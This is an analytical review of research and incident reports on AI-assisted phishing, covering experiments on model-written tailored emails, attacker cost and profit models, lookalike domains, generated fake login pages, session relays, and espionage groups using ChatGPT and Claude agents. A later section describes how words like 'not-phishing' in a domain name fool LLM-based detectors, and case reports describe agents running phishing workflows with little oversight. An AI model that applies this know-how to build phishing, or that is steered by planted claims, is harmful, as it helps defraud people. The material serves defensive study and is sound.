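Two studies from 2026 examined which details make a tailored email convincing. Both collected ratings instead of sending emails to real inboxes, so the researchers could use personal material without deceiving anyone at work.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 working adults in the United States, who described their jobs and named a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails for each of them at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

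| Information given to the model | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Participants were slightly more likely to say they would open the link when the email was more detailed, but only the difference between the most and least detailed emails was larger than chance could easily explain. Among those who said they would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose. If people behaved this way at work, security teams would also find tailored phishing harder to notice.

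The coworker's name may account for much of the increase at the highest level. GPT-4o chose the senders, and in 300 of the 358 most detailed emails it invented one who mentioned the real coworker. Participants said they would open the link in 47% of these. The published figures imply a share of only about 21% for the other 58 emails, lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. Since the researchers did not assign the senders at random, something else about the 58 emails could explain the difference.

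Participants' comments help explain why extra detail can backfire. Of 329 comments about how well an email fitted the person's work, a third were negative, typically because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Some participants found even accurate emails suspicious because they expected that kind of request to come by phone or chat. Such habits are hard for a model to infer from public web pages.

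These findings make it more plausible that mistakes weakened the TU Braunschweig emails based on long profiles. The survey participants had supplied the facts themselves, so GPT-4o started from correct information and still produced details that did not fit. Software that collects its facts from search results has more opportunities to make mistakes.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave five models recent posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had them write nearly 18,000 phishing emails. The profiles contained an average of eight or nine names of people, places, organizations and the like, while the emails contained between 17 and 50. Each email usually included only one or two personal details from the profile, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the models invented most of the rest.

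The researchers then recruited 70 people to rate a small selection of emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the participants saw phishing emails written by the models, and the other half saw real spear phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The model-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Both groups also rated harmless emails. The group that saw the models' emails rated the harmless ones 3.11 on average, so it found the phishing emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones.

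That comparison makes the models look better than they should. The participants were not the people the emails targeted, so they could not tell which details were invented and could judge only whether a message might suit somebody. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old work correspondence can easily look odd out of context. The researchers themselves said the real phishing emails were often poorly written, so the gap between 2.75 and 4.44 reflects both better prose and personal detail. Separating the two would have required a generic email written by a model.

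Neither set of ratings can predict how many people would click. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people chose to open the link 37% of the time even though they knew the emails were phishing, whereas about 10% of the employees at TU Braunschweig clicked on tailored emails that reached their inboxes. People who rate an email have to read it, while a busy employee may never open it. Neither ratings nor click rates measure whether people go on to enter their login details or make a payment. Ratings are more useful for comparing versions of an email and finding out why one seems more credible than another.

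### Why human experts tied in one study and won in the other

The experts matched the model in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, but at TU Braunschweig a person's emails got more than twice the click rate of the models' emails. The most likely reason for the difference is that the people and models had different tasks in the two experiments.

In the smaller experiment, a leading commercial model wrote a separate email for each recipient, while the experts wrote one email for everybody. In the TU Braunschweig experiment, the person also tailored every email, and the competing models were weaker ones, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

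The number of participants matters too. If the click rates in the smaller experiment had been 24% and 10%, as at TU Braunschweig, groups of 25 would have produced about six clicks and two or three, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance. The human advantage at TU Braunschweig is much less likely to be due to chance, because the gap is large and the researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from the same 4,010 people. However, a single researcher wrote all the emails to those 100 recipients, and someone else might have done better or worse.

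The volunteers in the smaller experiment were also unusually willing to click. They had signed up to receive emails related to their field, so any reasonably relevant offer may have been enough. Additional tailoring could therefore raise the click rate less than it could among employees who have just read a warning about phishing.

It is not clear what the person at TU Braunschweig did better. Since the information and the senders were the same, the difference must come from which details the emails used and how. Only 4 of the 24 people who clicked on the hand-written emails answered the researchers' questionnaire, far too few to show what persuaded them.

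More advanced models might exceed the person's 24.2%, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound. That figure reflects only seven minutes of one researcher's time. A model could read more pages than a person can in five minutes and might learn to choose details just as well. Neither experiment compared a leading model with an expert who tailors every email, so it is unknown which would get more clicks.

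An attacker who would otherwise send generic emails gains from tailoring them with a language model, even if an expert could do it better. One who would otherwise write to each target by hand would have lost more than half of the clicks per email by switching to the Braunschweig models, but could have written to thousands of people instead of a hundred. That trade suits a criminal who needs any one employee's password, but not an attacker who has to deceive a particular person, such as the bookkeeper at Corran Homes, and may get only one attempt.

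## What automation does to the cost of an attack

Whether it pays to reach more people with fewer clicks per email depends on what each email costs and what each click is worth. The expected profit of a campaign is roughly:

profit = (emails delivered × click rate × usable share × money kept per success) − (emails sent × cost per email) − fixed costs

The usable share is the share of clicks that yield something the attacker can exploit, such as a working password. Money kept is what remains after banks reverse transfers and accomplices take their cut. The cost per email includes the attacker's own time, and fixed costs include building any software.

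A language model mainly lowers the cost per email, which also lets the attacker send more of them. Tailoring the emails can raise the click rate. Building an automated system adds to the fixed costs. A better email has little effect on the usable share or the money kept, because both depend on what happens after the click.

### What an extra click costs

Czybik and colleagues at TU Braunschweig produced tailored emails for all 4,010 people with public information for about $120, or three cents per email. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated the computing cost at $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics card. The 3,310 emails they sent got 330 clicks, at about 30 cents per click.

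Some of those people would have clicked on a generic email anyway, so the cost of each extra click depends on which generic click rate is the baseline.

| Comparison | Clicks expected without tailoring | Extra clicks | Cost per extra click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generic emails (3.9%) | 125 | 205 | $0.48 |
| Generic emails to people with public information (5.9%) | 186 | 144 | $0.69 |

The second row is the fairer one, because it compares similar people.

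The researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. About six of the 24 people who clicked would probably have clicked on a generic email too, which leaves 18 extra clicks at 38 minutes each. Each extra click therefore costs about $22 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, but only $1.44 at a global average of $2.25. For an attacker who can hire cheap labor, the model therefore only halves the cost of an extra click.

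The model also saves time. The researcher would have needed about 92 hours to match its 144 extra clicks, whereas the software ran unattended and produced an email every 45 seconds. An attacker could rent more graphics cards to produce emails faster. The three-cent figure does not include domains, mail servers or the work of building the software.

### Estimates of the cost per email

Researchers had produced similar estimates before anyone tested such emails on a large group. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, fed the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament to OpenAI's models and generated tailored emails for more than 600 of them. He never sent the emails, so the experiment shows what they cost to generate but not how many recipients would have clicked. *SpearBot* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate method, in which a model rewrites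 each email until other models no longer flag it as phishing.

| Source | What the cost covers | Cost per email |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Writing with GPT-3.5 | Less than 1 cent |
| Hazell | Writing with GPT-4 | A few cents |
| Hazell | Writing with Claude | 1 cent |
| *SpearBot* | Writing and repeated revision with GPT-4 | 13–15 cents |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Writing from Instagram data | 0.2–0.4 cents |
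| Heiding and colleagues | Web research and writing | 4 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues | Web research and writing | 3 cents |

The *SpearBot* figure is probably too high. Its calculation treats half the text as output, which cost three times as much as input, although most of the text was input.

Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person researching four people by hand and writing to each of them. That work costs $19 per person at the American wage and $1.26 at the global one. Models have already removed nearly all of this cost, so further price cuts would make little difference. If the Braunschweig emails had cost a tenth as much, the attacker would have saved $89 on the whole campaign.

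Hazell argues that lower costs change who becomes a target. An attacker who spends half an hour on each person has to concentrate on the richest or most powerful. When tailoring an email costs a few cents, it can be worth doing for ordinary employees as well.

### The claim that phishing becomes 50 times more profitable

The figure of up to 50 times, from Heiding and colleagues, refers to profit, not to the cost of an email. It comes from an economic model that combines the click rates from their experiment with several assumptions:

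- A successful attack brings in $136, an industry estimate.
- Between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment. These are the shares of clicks that lead to sales in ordinary online marketing, with a median of 2.35%, because the researchers found no credible figures for phishing.
- Each email takes 15 minutes of work for the old spam email, 30 minutes for the experts' email and one minute for the automated tool.
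- Each email costs one cent for domains, since spam filters tend to block a domain after about 100 emails, plus four cents if a model writes it.

The table shows the resulting profit per hour of the attacker's time, after subtracting the global average wage that he could have earned elsewhere.

| Share of clicks that pay | Old spam email | Human experts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.90 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
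| 2.35% | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | $2.70 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

Heiding and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 50. In this table, the model's profit is about 82 times the experts' in the middle row and 36 times in the bottom row. The closest match is in the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and implies a ratio of about 55 in the bottom row. Because the experts' profit is close to zero, a small change in the wage can greatly change these ratios.

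A bigger problem is that the calculation counts the full writing time for every recipient, even though the experts wrote one email for their whole group and the spam email already existed. Someone who sends one email to thousands of people spends almost no time on each. The old spam email would then be profitable even in the top row, where a click is worth 82 cents. At a click rate of 12%, each email would earn about nine cents and cost one cent. The analysis is more informative about an attacker who would otherwise tailor every email by hand. The tool lets him produce 30 times as many emails per hour.

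The profits also depend on a 54% click rate among volunteers. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend $16,120 building the tool and recover it after targeting 2,832 people if 7.9% of clicks bring in money, 9,878 if 2.35% do, and 45,860 if only 0.6% do. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the attacker would have to target about 16,000 people in the first case and 70,000 in the second. In the third, the attacker would lose a little on every email and never recover the investment. Criminals who can copy or buy a finished tool would break even sooner.

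Finally, Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high.

### Why stolen passwords may not be the bottleneck

If attackers already have more stolen passwords than they can use, a model that helps them steal more adds little. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) makes this argument about theft from American bank accounts. The banks must refund most consumers who promptly report an unauthorized transfer, so they allow a transfer with only a password when they can reverse it later. A thief with a password therefore needs a money mule to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one.

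Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who believes he has found a job processing payments. The mule keeps $900 and sends the other $8,100 abroad by an irreversible transfer. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule.

Mules are hard to recruit and soon become useless, because banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) cites a Cisco report that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. It also cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled a single transfer. A thief with ten such mules can empty ten accounts, whether he has stolen 20 passwords or 2,000. So in the profit formula, the usable share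 falls as the number of clicks rises.

Florêncio and Herley also cite the price of stolen logins as evidence that accounts are hard to empty. Sellers offered logins for 5% of the account balance or less, and if emptying an account were easy, the seller would do it himself. But these are asking prices, and nobody had observed an actual sale. Buyers who expect to be cheated would also offer little, as they had argued in earlier work.

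In five thefts from businesses and a charity that Krebs reported, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million. These individual cases do not establish a typical recovery rate, but they show how much an attacker can lose after a successful theft.

### People who reply but never pay

Many frauds involve a conversation, which makes the attacker's time a major cost. Herley (2012) argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that fraudsters use a story most people recognize as a scam because it drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, but many of those people would become suspicious after the scammer had spent time on them. StatsChat's summary of the paper, *Why Nigeria?* (2012), describes dealing with people who reply as the largest cost of such a scam.

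A better email can be less profitable if it draws many replies from people who never pay. In an invented example, a scammer sends 10,000 emails with an absurd story and gets 20 replies, and five people eventually pay $500 each. A polished version gets 200 replies, and eight people pay. If each conversation costs $10 of the scammer's time, the absurd version makes a profit of $2,300 and the polished one $2,000. If a model conducts the conversations for 50 cents each, the profits are $2,490 and $3,900.

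| Email | Income | Profit if a person replies | Profit if a model replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd story, 20 replies | $2,500 | $2,300 | $2,490 |
| Polished story, 200 replies | $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,900 |

If the scammer uses a model only to write the first email, his profit falls by $300. If the model also handles the replies, he can afford to talk to people who will probably never pay, so a polished story becomes the better choice.

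Hazell predicted in 2023 that AI agents could talk with targets and win their trust before an attack, but he did not test this. The example also assumes that a model persuades as many people to pay as a human scammer would. If it persuaded only four of the eight payers, the polished story would earn $1,900, less than a human scammer makes with the absurd one.

### Which attackers gain most

The shortage of mules is the strongest objection when criminals steal passwords to consumers' bank accounts, the only case Florêncio and Herley claim to cover. Even there, extra passwords have some value, because a thief with few mules can choose the accounts with the most money. A model might also write the fake job offers that attract mules. But each mule still has to be a real person with a bank account, and the bank can freeze that account however good the job offer was.

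Automation most clearly helps with scams that require long conversations. The victim makes the payment herself, so the scammer does not need to break into her account. The hours he spends talking to victims limit how many he can defraud, so a model that takes over these conversations saves him much more work than one that only writes the opening email. He still needs somewhere to receive the money, so at a large enough scale he could run short of accounts.

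Writing and conversation are probably not the main expense in business email compromise. The criminal who targeted Corran Homes stood to gain $48,000. Even at American wages, half an hour of research and writing per target would cost about $19, which would pay for itself if one attempt in 2,500 succeeded. Saving that $19 matters less than finding a real invoice and an account that can receive a large transfer. According to the security firm KELA, these payments also go to accounts that mules control. But one account can receive far more from a company's invoice than from a typical consumer's savings, so the criminal needs fewer mules for the same income.

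Spies do not need money mules because they want information, so Heiding and colleagues leave espionage out of their calculations. For an intelligence service, faster research and writing can lead directly to more targets, as long as it has the capacity to go through the mailboxes it breaks into.

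## Lookalike domains and fake login pages

The cost estimates so far mainly cover research and writing. An attacker who wants passwords also needs a convincing domain, a way to send mail from it, and a fake login page. Criminals could get all of these cheaply before language models existed, and nobody has measured how much a model helps with most of them.

### Inventing and registering names

Free software has long generated lookalike domain names. The program dnstwist, which doesn't need a language model, lists misspellings and other variants of a given domain and can check which ones are already registered.

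Attackers were producing lookalike domain names in bulk by 2023, when assistants were only beginning to spread. Koide and colleagues built their PhishReplicant system to find names that criminals had evidently generated in series. One series of 822 names imitated Amazon's Japanese site. Each name contained two different misspellings of Amazon's name and six characters that varied between domains. In four weeks, the system detected 3,498 domains that attackers had acquired, and 2,821 of them hosted phishing sites within a month. A larger collection of about 205,000 names, gathered over 150 days, targeted 265 brands in 35 countries. A simple script appears to have produced the swapped letters and random strings.

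A language model can also generate lookalike domains. Welch (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection*, needed examples to train a detector, so he gave OpenAI's o3-mini about 500 real lookalike domains and asked for more. After adding a list of large companies, he had about 2,300 training examples. He found that the model's names closely resembled the real lookalikes, which suggests that the model matched existing methods but not that it improved on them.

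A model might do better than a program that shuffles letters at finding names that depend on meaning. Given the news that Alderpoint was moving its invoices online, it could suggest alderpoint-billing.example. But a person can think of that name in a minute, and an attack on one bookkeeper needs only one domain. Neither Koide and colleagues nor Welch tested whether a model's names fool more people or stay off blocklists longer, so their work provides no evidence that models help attackers choose better names.

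Heiding and colleagues estimated that filters block a domain after about 100 emails, so a campaign of 10,000 emails would need about 100 domains. Registering them by hand is tedious. A model can do it, as one did for the Russian espionage operators mentioned earlier, but so can a script that sends orders to a registrar, a company that sells domain names. For a criminal who cannot program, the benefit may simply be that the model writes the script.

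### Mail servers and hosting

The owner of a new domain must publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records before its mail can pass those checks. A model can write the records and explain error messages, which probably helps a beginner. But mail companies publish instructions for their paying customers, and many criminals avoid the task by using an ordinary mailing service. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes campaigns from 2025 that went out through Zoho Forms and SendGrid, two services with many legitimate customers.

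A language model cannot make a forged message pass a correctly enforced DMARC policy, because the attacker controls neither the real domain's servers nor its signing key. The attacker still has to break into a real account, spoof a domain whose owner does not enforce a policy, or use a lookalike domain.

Hosting has changed more visibly, because AI website builders both design and host sites. Lovable, for example, creates a site from a written description and publishes it for free on the company's domain, so the attacker needs neither a server nor a new domain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found criminals using a builder that publishes sites without verifying the user's email address or phone number.

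Free hosting is older than these tools, though, and criminals also put fake login pages on services such as Google Sites. An address on a builder's domain resembles the real one less than a good lookalike domain does. Lovable lets only paying customers attach their own domain.

### Copying a login page

Phishing kits set a high baseline for fake pages. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. The kits covered 23 languages, and their targets included credit unions (112 kits) and delivery companies (77) as well as large banks. Nearly half of the kits blocked visitors from addresses linked to search engines, security companies or researchers, which makes a fake page harder to discover. Much of the code was reused, and 126 kits contained almost identical blocklists. Ousat and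 colleagues conclude that kits let even people with little technical expertise run phishing campaigns.

An attacker without a suitable phishing kit can save the real page from a browser and change where its form sends the data. Proofpoint says that copying a site's code was always possible, but designing a believable new site took time and skill.

The most thorough test of models at this task is *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models created login pages imitating Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo from written descriptions, screenshots or the real page's code. Software then entered made-up login details on each page, submitted the form and checked whether the details had been saved to a file. Of the 28,121 pages that displayed properly, 39% passed. The researchers compared the generated pages with 64 real phishing kits for the same brands. The last column of the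 table shows how many pages were flagged by Phishpedia, a detector that looks for the logos of known brands.

| Source of the pages | Captured the login | Brand name visible | Logo recognized | Flagged by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 39% | 84% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 94% | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Real phishing kits | 58% | 91% | 42% | 53% |

Criminals can pick a good model, so the average across all models matters little to them. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, produced working pages and reproduced names and logos more often than the kits did. The newer GPT-5 did much worse. It mostly produced generic, unbranded login pages, and some of its code sent visitors to the real site without recording their details. Lower capability probably doesn't explain these results, and Ji and colleagues think the model may have been holding back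 harmful behavior.

The researchers also conclude that three models beat the kits at capturing logins: GPT-4.1 (90%), Llama 4 (79%) and Gemini (71%), compared with 58% for the kits. However, the 58% counts as failures 13 kits that the researchers could not test because the address for the stolen data was still a placeholder, which a criminal would fill in before using the kit. Of the other 51 kits, 37 (73%) worked. That is slightly above Gemini's result and, with so few kits, not clearly different from Llama 4's, so only GPT-4.1 has a convincing lead.

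The pages looked less impressive. Sixty-one participants compared them side by side with the originals and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02, and GPT-4.1 reached 3.05. A page with a low rating might still fool a victim, who has no original to compare it with. Ji and colleagues do not report ratings for the kits, which would have shown how similar a successful fake usually is.

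This experiment assumed an attacker who could not edit the code, even to insert the real logo as phishing kits do. The models' pages were rated lowest (1.35) when the instructions included a cleaned-up version of the real page's code, though saving that page in a browser would have produced a much closer copy. A slightly more skilled attacker could therefore do better than these ratings suggest, with or without a model.

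An attacker can easily retry when a generated page fails. Gemini took 22 seconds per page and cost a fifth of a cent, and the attacker can enter an invented password to check that the page works. But someone who already has a working kit for PayPal gains little from generating another page. A model should help more with a company that no kit imitates, such as Alderpoint, because the attacker would otherwise have to copy the page by hand. Ji and colleagues tested only four famous brands, so they did not measure how large that benefit is.

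Many of the models' pages escaped detection by Phishpedia only because they lacked a recognizable logo, so the results don't show that models produce stealthier pages than kits. When GPT-4.1 reproduced the logo well, as it usually did for Facebook and Amazon, Phishpedia flagged more than 85% of its pages.

### AI website builders in real attacks

Criminals were using AI website builders for phishing by early 2025. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, 2025) describes copies of several brands' login pages that attackers built with v0, a tool from Vercel. The attackers also stored the pages and the copied logos on Vercel's servers, which can make a site look more trustworthy to security software. Researchers at Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, built similar pages themselves. An Okta executive told Axios that the company had never before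 seen criminals use generative AI to build the phishing site itself (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025). Vercel restricted access to the pages. Okta's researchers do not say how many people the pages deceived.

From February 2025, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in emails every month. Many led to pages that played only a small part in the attack. In one campaign, which sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organizations, the Lovable page showed a simple math puzzle meant to keep out automated scanners. Anyone who solved it reached a fake Microsoft login page run by Tycoon, a phishing kit that criminals rent. The two examples Unit 42 found in May 2025 also linked to separate sites that stole the passwords. According to Daily Security Review's *GenAI Powers Harder-to-Detect Phishing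 Threats*, Unit 42 called the AI-generated phishing of the time "relatively rudimentary".

In June 2025, Proofpoint found a fake UPS site that ran entirely on Lovable. It collected personal details, card numbers and codes sent by text message, then forwarded them to a Telegram channel. The project behind the site was public, so it was in effect a phishing kit that other users could copy and adapt by asking the AI to change the branding and where the data was sent.

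Proofpoint's researchers needed only one or two prompts to create working phishing sites on Lovable, and the tool added deceptive wording of its own. In July 2025, Lovable began checking users' requests and scanning published sites daily. It also removed the UPS project and a group of hundreds of phishing domains.

The problem extended beyond one or two builders. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that ThreatLabz, the research team at the security company Zscaler, identified 413,524 instances of AI-generated websites and classified 37,447 of them, or 9%, as malicious. The count shows that criminals have adopted these tools, but it doesn't measure whether they now steal more passwords.

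The clearest advantage of using a language model is speed, but its value depends on how long each site stays up. Netcraft, a company that gets fraudulent sites taken offline, puts its median takedown time at 33 minutes. If a page disappears that quickly, a criminal has to replace it often, and building each one in 30 seconds is useful. But a criminal with a phishing kit can also put the same files on a new domain within minutes.

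### Relaying a live login

Many accounts require a second proof of identity, so a copied login page is often not enough to get in. Attackers can get around this with a fake site that passes the victim's login details to the real one. When the real site requires a code, the fake site prompts the victim for it and passes that on too. The real site then issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. The attacker takes the token and can use the account without logging in again.

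Criminals can relay a login by hand. In a campaign that Okta analyzed in May 2025, victims saw a page that seemed to be loading while operators typed the stolen passwords into the real site, which then sent login requests to the victims' phones. The Tycoon kit automates this relay. Even ordinary kits collected codes before assistants were common. Ousat and colleagues monitored Telegram accounts that received what kits stole, mostly in early 2023, and found 425 codes from text messages in the stolen data.

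Anthropic's 2026 report describes a more recent case involving a Russian-speaking criminal group it calls GTG-50020. The group, which had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, sent victims to lookalike domains that posed as identity verification sites. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify their customers' identities through "know your customer" checks, in which a new customer typically submits an identity document.

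The group's server relayed the real check to each victim. When the victim completed it, the group captured the documents and the verified session, which it then used from its own machines to get into the victim's account. Because the check was real, the victim had little reason for suspicion other than the site's address.

This scheme appears in a report on AI misuse, but Anthropic does not say that a model played any part in the relay. It also does not say who chose the domains or who wrote the relay software. Anthropic does say that elsewhere in the group's operations, AI agents searched for weaknesses in target companies' web applications and tried to exploit them, sometimes without human supervision. The group also used stolen access to AI services for its attacks.

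Anthropic says more generally that some of the criminals in its report used Claude as an engineering assistant to create phishing kits. A model could plausibly have helped with the relay in the same way, but that would not by itself show uplift, since criminals can rent a relay from Tycoon. Anthropic doesn't say how many victims the scheme had or compare it with a scheme built without AI.

Some login methods defeat a relay even when the page fools the user. Bordjiba and De la Hoz recommend systems that cryptographically tie a user's login to the domain where she enrolled. The login fails on a lookalike domain, so using a model to make more convincing pages or names does not help an attacker. Okta sells such a system, but the method does not depend on its product.

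### Wrong addresses from assistants

Assistants can also put people at risk without an attacker's involvement, by giving them the wrong web address. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. A criminal could register one of the unclaimed domains and receive any visitors an assistant sends there.

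Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because it counted distinct domains rather than answers. If a model gave a bank's correct address nine times and an invented one once, half of the domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers. Netcraft also reports no case of a criminal registering an address that a model had invented.

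When someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a live phishing page on Google Sites. A criminal had already built the page, and the model recommended it rather than making up an address. One example is not enough to tell how often this happens.

*Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) tested newer models on 36 brands that phishers often imitate, asking each model to list exactly 50 domains that belonged to a brand. From memory, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 82% right on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 54%. It made no mistakes for some well-known brands but invented domains for brands with fewer domains, such as Fastly and Roblox. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 5% when it could use a web search tool, mainly because the searches often failed and it made up domains instead.

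These error rates probably overstate the danger to ordinary users. Someone who wants to log in needs only one address, usually the brand's best-known one, while asking for exactly 50 makes a model more likely to invent some. But both studies found more errors for smaller brands, which suggests that customers of a local credit union should be more careful with such answers than customers of a global bank.

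### Models as detectors of lookalike names

Defenders can use language models to search for lookalike domains among the many new names that appear every day. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) describes a system that matches each new name with the most similar one on a list of 100,000 popular domains. A language model then reviews about 100 of these pairs at a time and picks out the names that look like imitations. With Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, the system was 94.7% accurate on a test set of 1,649 lookalike domains. In a month of real use, it flagged 34,359 of 2.09 million new domains, 2.5 times as many as the methods it was compared with.

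A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of two million harmless names a month would produce 20,000 false alarms. Legitimate companies also register names that look suspicious. Welch trained a small model to recognize lookalikes with 98% accuracy, but it flagged the real domain of Duke Energy, an American power company, apparently because the name contains a hyphen.

A domain's name alone often doesn't show who owns it. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a domain belonged to a particular brand, the models wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the brand's real domains. With access to public registration records, they wrongly rejected 20% to 33%. The test favored models that could read these records, because the researchers had relied heavily on them to decide which domains were genuine. In practice, many owners hide their details in these records.

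An attacker can also add words to the domain name to mislead the detector. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba and colleagues added words such as "not-phishing" or "official" to made-up lookalike names for 64 brands and asked five models whether to raise an alert. Because length alone might change a model's answer, they compared each claim with a harmless expression of the same length, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing".

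Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90% of the domain names with harmless expressions but only 45% of those that included a denial of danger, even though the researchers had given it the brand's real domain. In a test where the same model was not given the real domain, adding words that claimed approval increased its alert rate from 32% to 98%. Other models' alert rates hardly changed. When Gemma 3 27B was given the brand's real domain, denials reduced its alert rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

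Adding such a word costs the attacker nothing and does not require a model. But it might backfire, because a person who notices "not-phishing" in a link may become suspicious. Chiba and colleagues tested only names they had constructed and gave the models no information about the website or its owner, so their results do not show how often the trick would work against a detector that also examines the page, or whether criminals use it.

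## Cases reported by providers and security firms

Case reports describe real attackers, whereas in the experiments researchers played the attacker. But each reporter sees only part of what attackers do. A provider such as OpenAI can read an attacker's requests to its model, but usually can't follow the text once the attacker copies it into an email. A security firm sees the emails, websites and malware that reach targets, and has to infer from traces in them whether the attacker used a model.

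### One espionage group seen from two sides

In October 2025, OpenAI and the security firm Volexity both described the same group of spies. Volexity calls it UTA0388 and believes it works in China's interests, with a focus on Taiwan. The targets listed in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) include Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organizations linked to critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing emails.

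The operators used ChatGPT to write phishing messages in English, Chinese and Japanese and to help develop malware. A typical message was short, formal and polite, and was written as if from an academic, someone in the industry or a conference. The operators often asked ChatGPT to change the tone, use regional terms or mention a specific institution. They were careless about other details and left implausible contact information in the signatures.

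OpenAI concluded that the group mainly sought "incremental efficiency" in work it was already doing. The company saw no sign that its models had enabled anything beyond well-documented public techniques. In its view, the operators gained fluent, locally appropriate language and faster routine programming and troubleshooting.

Volexity studied the group through its emails and malware. Its researchers Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair published their findings as *APT Meets GPT*, according to the malware catalog Malpedia. They found emails in five languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German) from invented researchers at invented organizations, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. At first, the emails linked directly to an archive file containing malware. Later, the group often built trust over several messages before sending the link. Anyone who ran the program in the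 archive gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

Many of UTA0388's phishing emails made little sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that some mixed English, Mandarin and German in a single message. Some of the malware archives also contained pornographic videos, nonsensical text or Buddhist chants. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to write and send material, in some cases with little or no human oversight.

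The operators adjusted regional vocabulary in ChatGPT, which seems inconsistent with sending emails in three languages at once. The group may have used more than one tool. OpenAI mentions English, Chinese and Japanese but not French or German. It also saw the operators research how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They wanted software that would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write something of interest to each one. OpenAI could not confirm whether they built it. If they did, that software may have written the incoherent emails, and ChatGPT may have produced only the emails that people checked.

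OpenAI's rating therefore covers what its own models added, which may be less than what the group gained from all the models it used.

The harm is just as uncertain. Volexity said it did not have enough data to judge whether the group's use of models had succeeded, although it expected the volume of tailored emails to create many opportunities. Infosecurity Magazine reports a modest volume of up to 26 emails in three days. The researcher who wrote tailored emails by hand at TU Braunschweig needed seven minutes for each, so one person could have written 26 in about three hours. Few people could have written them in five languages, though the results make it unclear whether the model could.

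### Workflows that send the emails themselves

A Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used models for far more of the work. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and military drone makers.

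Claude prepared target lists, domains and mail servers. It also ran workflows that sent the phishing emails and then monitored the group's servers for signs that a victim had fallen for one. The human operators stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions for these workflows. In the cyber operations Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

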